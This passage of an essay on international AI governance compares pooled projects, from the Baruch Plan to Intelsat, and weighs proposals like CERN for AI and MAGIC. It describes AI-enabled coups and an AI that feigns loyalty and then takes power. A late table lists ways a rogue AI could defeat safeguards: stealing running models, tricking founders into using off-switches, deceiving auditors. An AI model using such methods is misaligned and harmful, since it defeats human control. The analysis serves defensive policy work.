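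Pooling scientists also let in a spy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Some Americans on the project were spying too, so keeping the British out would not have protected the secret.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee advising the US government proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The committee doubted that inspectors could catch a country diverting material from a legal plant. If the authority alone were allowed to run such plants, finding one run by a country would be enough to prove a violation.

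Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would remain. Soviet officials feared that the authority would have a Western majority and interfere in their economy. Under the American plan, they would also have had to abandon their secret bomb project while the Americans still had the weapons and the knowledge. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union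 tested a bomb in August 1949.

A joint AI project would also have to settle who goes first. The leading country would want its rivals to stop their own projects before it shared its models, and the rivals would want to see the models before they stopped. The two sides could trade small concessions, such as opening one data centre each. The question of who gets a veto is harder to settle in small steps. A great power will probably refuse to join a pool that can punish it against its will. But a pool whose strongest members have a veto, as in the draft treaty to halt AI development, can't act against the countries best able to build a dangerous system.

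### Smallpox eradication

The Soviet Union started a more successful joint effort in 1958, when its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, asked the World Health Organization to eradicate smallpox. The WHO agreed the next year. The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine over about two decades. The United States contributed money, staff and vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the WHO's intensified campaign from 1967.

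During the campaign to eradicate smallpox, the affected countries kept control of their own vaccination programmes and paid about two thirds of the total cost of roughly $300 million. The WHO set common standards, and laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested the vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

Cooperation was easier because neither superpower had to give up anything it needed. Smallpox was also well suited to eradication, since it infected only people, its rash was easy to recognise, and a good vaccine already existed. But according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, the Soviet Union was preparing smallpox as a weapon during the same years. A country could likewise help to hunt down a rogue AI while secretly keeping a copy.

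### COVAX and the export bans

COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, pooled money but did not control the factories. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran it with the WHO and another vaccine body, CEPI. They aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. COVAX delivered its billionth dose on 15 January 2022. By then, people worldwide had received more than 9 billion doses.

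Many rich governments joined COVAX and also made their own deals with manufacturers. In January 2021 researchers at Duke University estimated that high-income countries, with 16% of the world's people, had bought 60% of the doses sold so far. Canada's contracts and options came to about ten doses per person.

COVAX relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government halted most vaccine exports, and the institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. The European Union began requiring export licences in January, and in March Italy refused one for 250,000 doses bound for Australia. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, two years after its target date for delivery.

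Governments weakened this pool without leaving it, by buying first and controlling their borders. The same could happen with AI chips in an emergency, because so much of their production is in Taiwan.

### Three designs for a joint AI project

Current proposals for a joint AI project are meant to build advanced AI safely, not to fight an AI adversary. But in an emergency, the project's chips, staff and models would be obvious resources for a common defence.

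In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed an AI research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory (Centre for Future Generations, *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path*, 2024). The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* gives a detailed blueprint for one. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a world monopoly on advanced AI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to manage the arrival of very advanced AI, proposes a US-led group of democracies in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

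| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and associated countries, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Any country that joins the ban, perhaps led by the US and China | Nine founders, with China and others free to apply |
| Voting | Strategic decisions could need a supermajority of full members and of founders | Not specified | US has 52%; major decisions need two thirds of votes and of founders |
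| Projects outside | Allowed | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval needed above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Security | Only full members see the most sensitive work | One guarded site cut off from the Internet | Founders each hold part of the encrypted model and have off-switches |

CERN for AI would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Member governments would set the strategy, managers would make daily decisions, and companies could advise but not vote. Members could suspend or expel a country that leaked technology. The design is a reasonable way to pool European researchers and chips, but it would leave American and Chinese companies free to continue developing AI.

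Hausenloy and colleagues would have member states order cloud companies to refuse large training runs. MAGIC's own scientists would work in separate groups, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, and accept background checks and lifestyle monitoring. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and move on to more capable ones only after proving those safe. *Taking control* (2023) would also have MAGIC stop others from developing advanced AI illegally. Many countries could join the ban and share the benefits without seeing the most advanced research. But Hausenloy and colleagues leave out the voting rules, a serious gap in a plan for a world monopoly. They also set aside whether governments would agree.

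Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes as its model the body that owned the first global satellite communications network. The United States founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, after only two years of preparation. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, but 14 kinds of decision required another 12.5%, which meant some European support. For budgets, launches and a few other matters, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then overrule Europe with their help but could not act alone. The United States also promised to renegotiate, and new terms in 1973 capped its share at 40%.

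In the AGI version, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but a major decision, such as releasing a model, would also need the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders would share 15%, 10% would be reserved for countries that obey the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have just over two thirds of the votes (52 of 77), and the need for five other founders to agree would be the only restraint on it.

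The promise to renegotiate would also be worth less than it was for satellites. Europe could wait then because it expected to catch up. Under the AGI plan, members might settle the final terms as late as five years after AGI arrived, when the United States might hardly need its partners.

Forethought proposes a project that would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The aim is to gain a long enough lead that the project can slow down at the most dangerous stage. It might never slow down, which is also a risk with national plans to gain a lead.

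### Bostrom's case for strong global governance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for a powerful world body in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that, by default, devastates the civilisation that discovers it. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

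One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Even if nearly everyone behaved well, a few people would not, and ordinary policing could not stop them all in advance. In another example, a new weapon rewards whichever state strikes first. Bostrom argues that a world facing both dangers would need extremely effective preventive policing and a global authority able to make states cooperate. He accepts that such powers could serve a tyrant, and does not conclude that governments should create them now.

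Part of this argument applies to an AI adversary, because one careless developer could be enough to create it, however responsible the others were. But unlike the weapons in Bostrom's examples, an AI adversary could try to take over the police. It would have good reason to break into a worldwide surveillance system, where it could learn its opponents' plans.

Bostrom has since proposed a less centralised way to build AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a model in which one or more companies, with shareholders in many countries, would build AGI under rules that governments set. This model is meant to be more practical than a new international body, especially if AGI arrives soon.

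### One target and one prize

In Christiano's scenario, the AI first takes control of one company and then has to absorb others. If governments had already merged the leading projects, that first step could give it most of the world's best models and the chips to run them, with no comparable AI outside to oppose it.

Supporters of a single project reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five projects each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does is about 23%, which is higher than the risk from a single project with a 10% chance. But if one of the five lost control, the other four would still have chips and models for defence, whereas if the single project did, there might be nobody left who could respond. Five projects are therefore better only if the world could survive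 one of them losing control.

Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, tentatively conclude that merging Western AGI projects would be bad because it would concentrate power. They also suggest that a merger could provoke China to blockade Taiwan or try harder to steal the merged project's models.

The other danger is that people inside the project or the government would use the pool to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025):

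- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems loyal only to them.
- They could give an AI a secret loyalty, which it would build into later systems, including military ones.
- They could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a coup.

The report argues that a single project would make all this easier. Outside experts would know too little to find a secret loyalty, and there would be no rival AI of similar ability to monitor the project's systems. The government and army would also depend on one supplier, so a single flaw could affect all the AI they used.

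A human coup could also help an AI adversary. Forethought warns that if plotters relied on an AI that only pretended to be loyal, their coup could succeed for a while before the AI took power itself. A reader commenting online on *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters would have to trust the AI because they could not easily use other people to control it.

### Safeguards that an adversary could turn around

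Forethought's AGI design would divide the encrypted model file among the founders and give them off-switches for the data centres. Its coup report recommends separate development teams, outside auditors, and digital fingerprints (short codes that show whether anyone has changed a file). These measures mainly protect against people, and an AI adversary might get around some of them.

| Safeguard | What it prevents people from doing | How an AI adversary might respond |
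|---|---|---|
| Divide the encrypted model file | Using the model without the other founders' consent | Steal the complete model while it is running |
| Give founders off-switches | Seizing the data centres for one country | Trick a founder into switching off the defenders' AI |
| Split development among teams | Adding a secret loyalty without colleagues noticing | Influence every team, if all of them use the same AI |
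| Keep fingerprints in several places | Changing a finished model unnoticed | Introduce a flaw during training |
| Admit outside auditors | Hiding how the project uses its AI | Deceive auditors who rely on the project's AI |

The off-switches are the clearest example. Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use them alone. If one could, an adversary with an independent 5% chance of deceiving each of the nine founders would have a 37% chance of shutting down the defence. Requiring three founders to agree would reduce this to less than 1%, but three allies would then have to agree before they could stop the project if the United States seized it.

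Forethought's coup report mentions the Quebec Agreement as a possible model for distributing decisions between countries. Britain's experience suggests that the allies would also need physical leverage to back up their rights. Half of the project's chips would be on American soil, where the United States could disconnect a foreign off-switch. The other half of the data centres would be in the founders' own territory, and the Netherlands and Japan would have more leverage if the project still depended on their chipmaking equipment.

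The coup report also advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If governments do centralise, it recommends that legislators, courts and ideally allied nations supervise the project, and that several organisations sell access to its models. Access to each AI ability would depend on how dangerous it is. People who protect critical systems would get hacking tools first, and most planning and strategy tools would be widely available. The project would not share military tools widely, and several government bodies would oversee them.

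For defence against an AI adversary, this favours sharing resources but keeping control separate. A country could use a common detection program on its own networks and keep its own backups, so the capture of one office would not disarm everyone. But every extra copy of a powerful tool is another the adversary could steal. Countries could also pool incident data under joint control without pooling their most powerful models. An adversary would gain much less by capturing an office that could demand reports but not command data centres than by capturing MAGIC.

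Emergency powers would also need an end date. The Combined Boards closed because Germany and Japan had surrendered, but it might be impossible to confirm that every copy of a rogue AI was gone. A joint body could use that uncertainty to keep its powers indefinitely. Members could make the powers lapse after 90 days unless two thirds of the members voted to renew them. An AI adversary might then stay quiet until a renewal failed, so members would need a way to restore the powers quickly.
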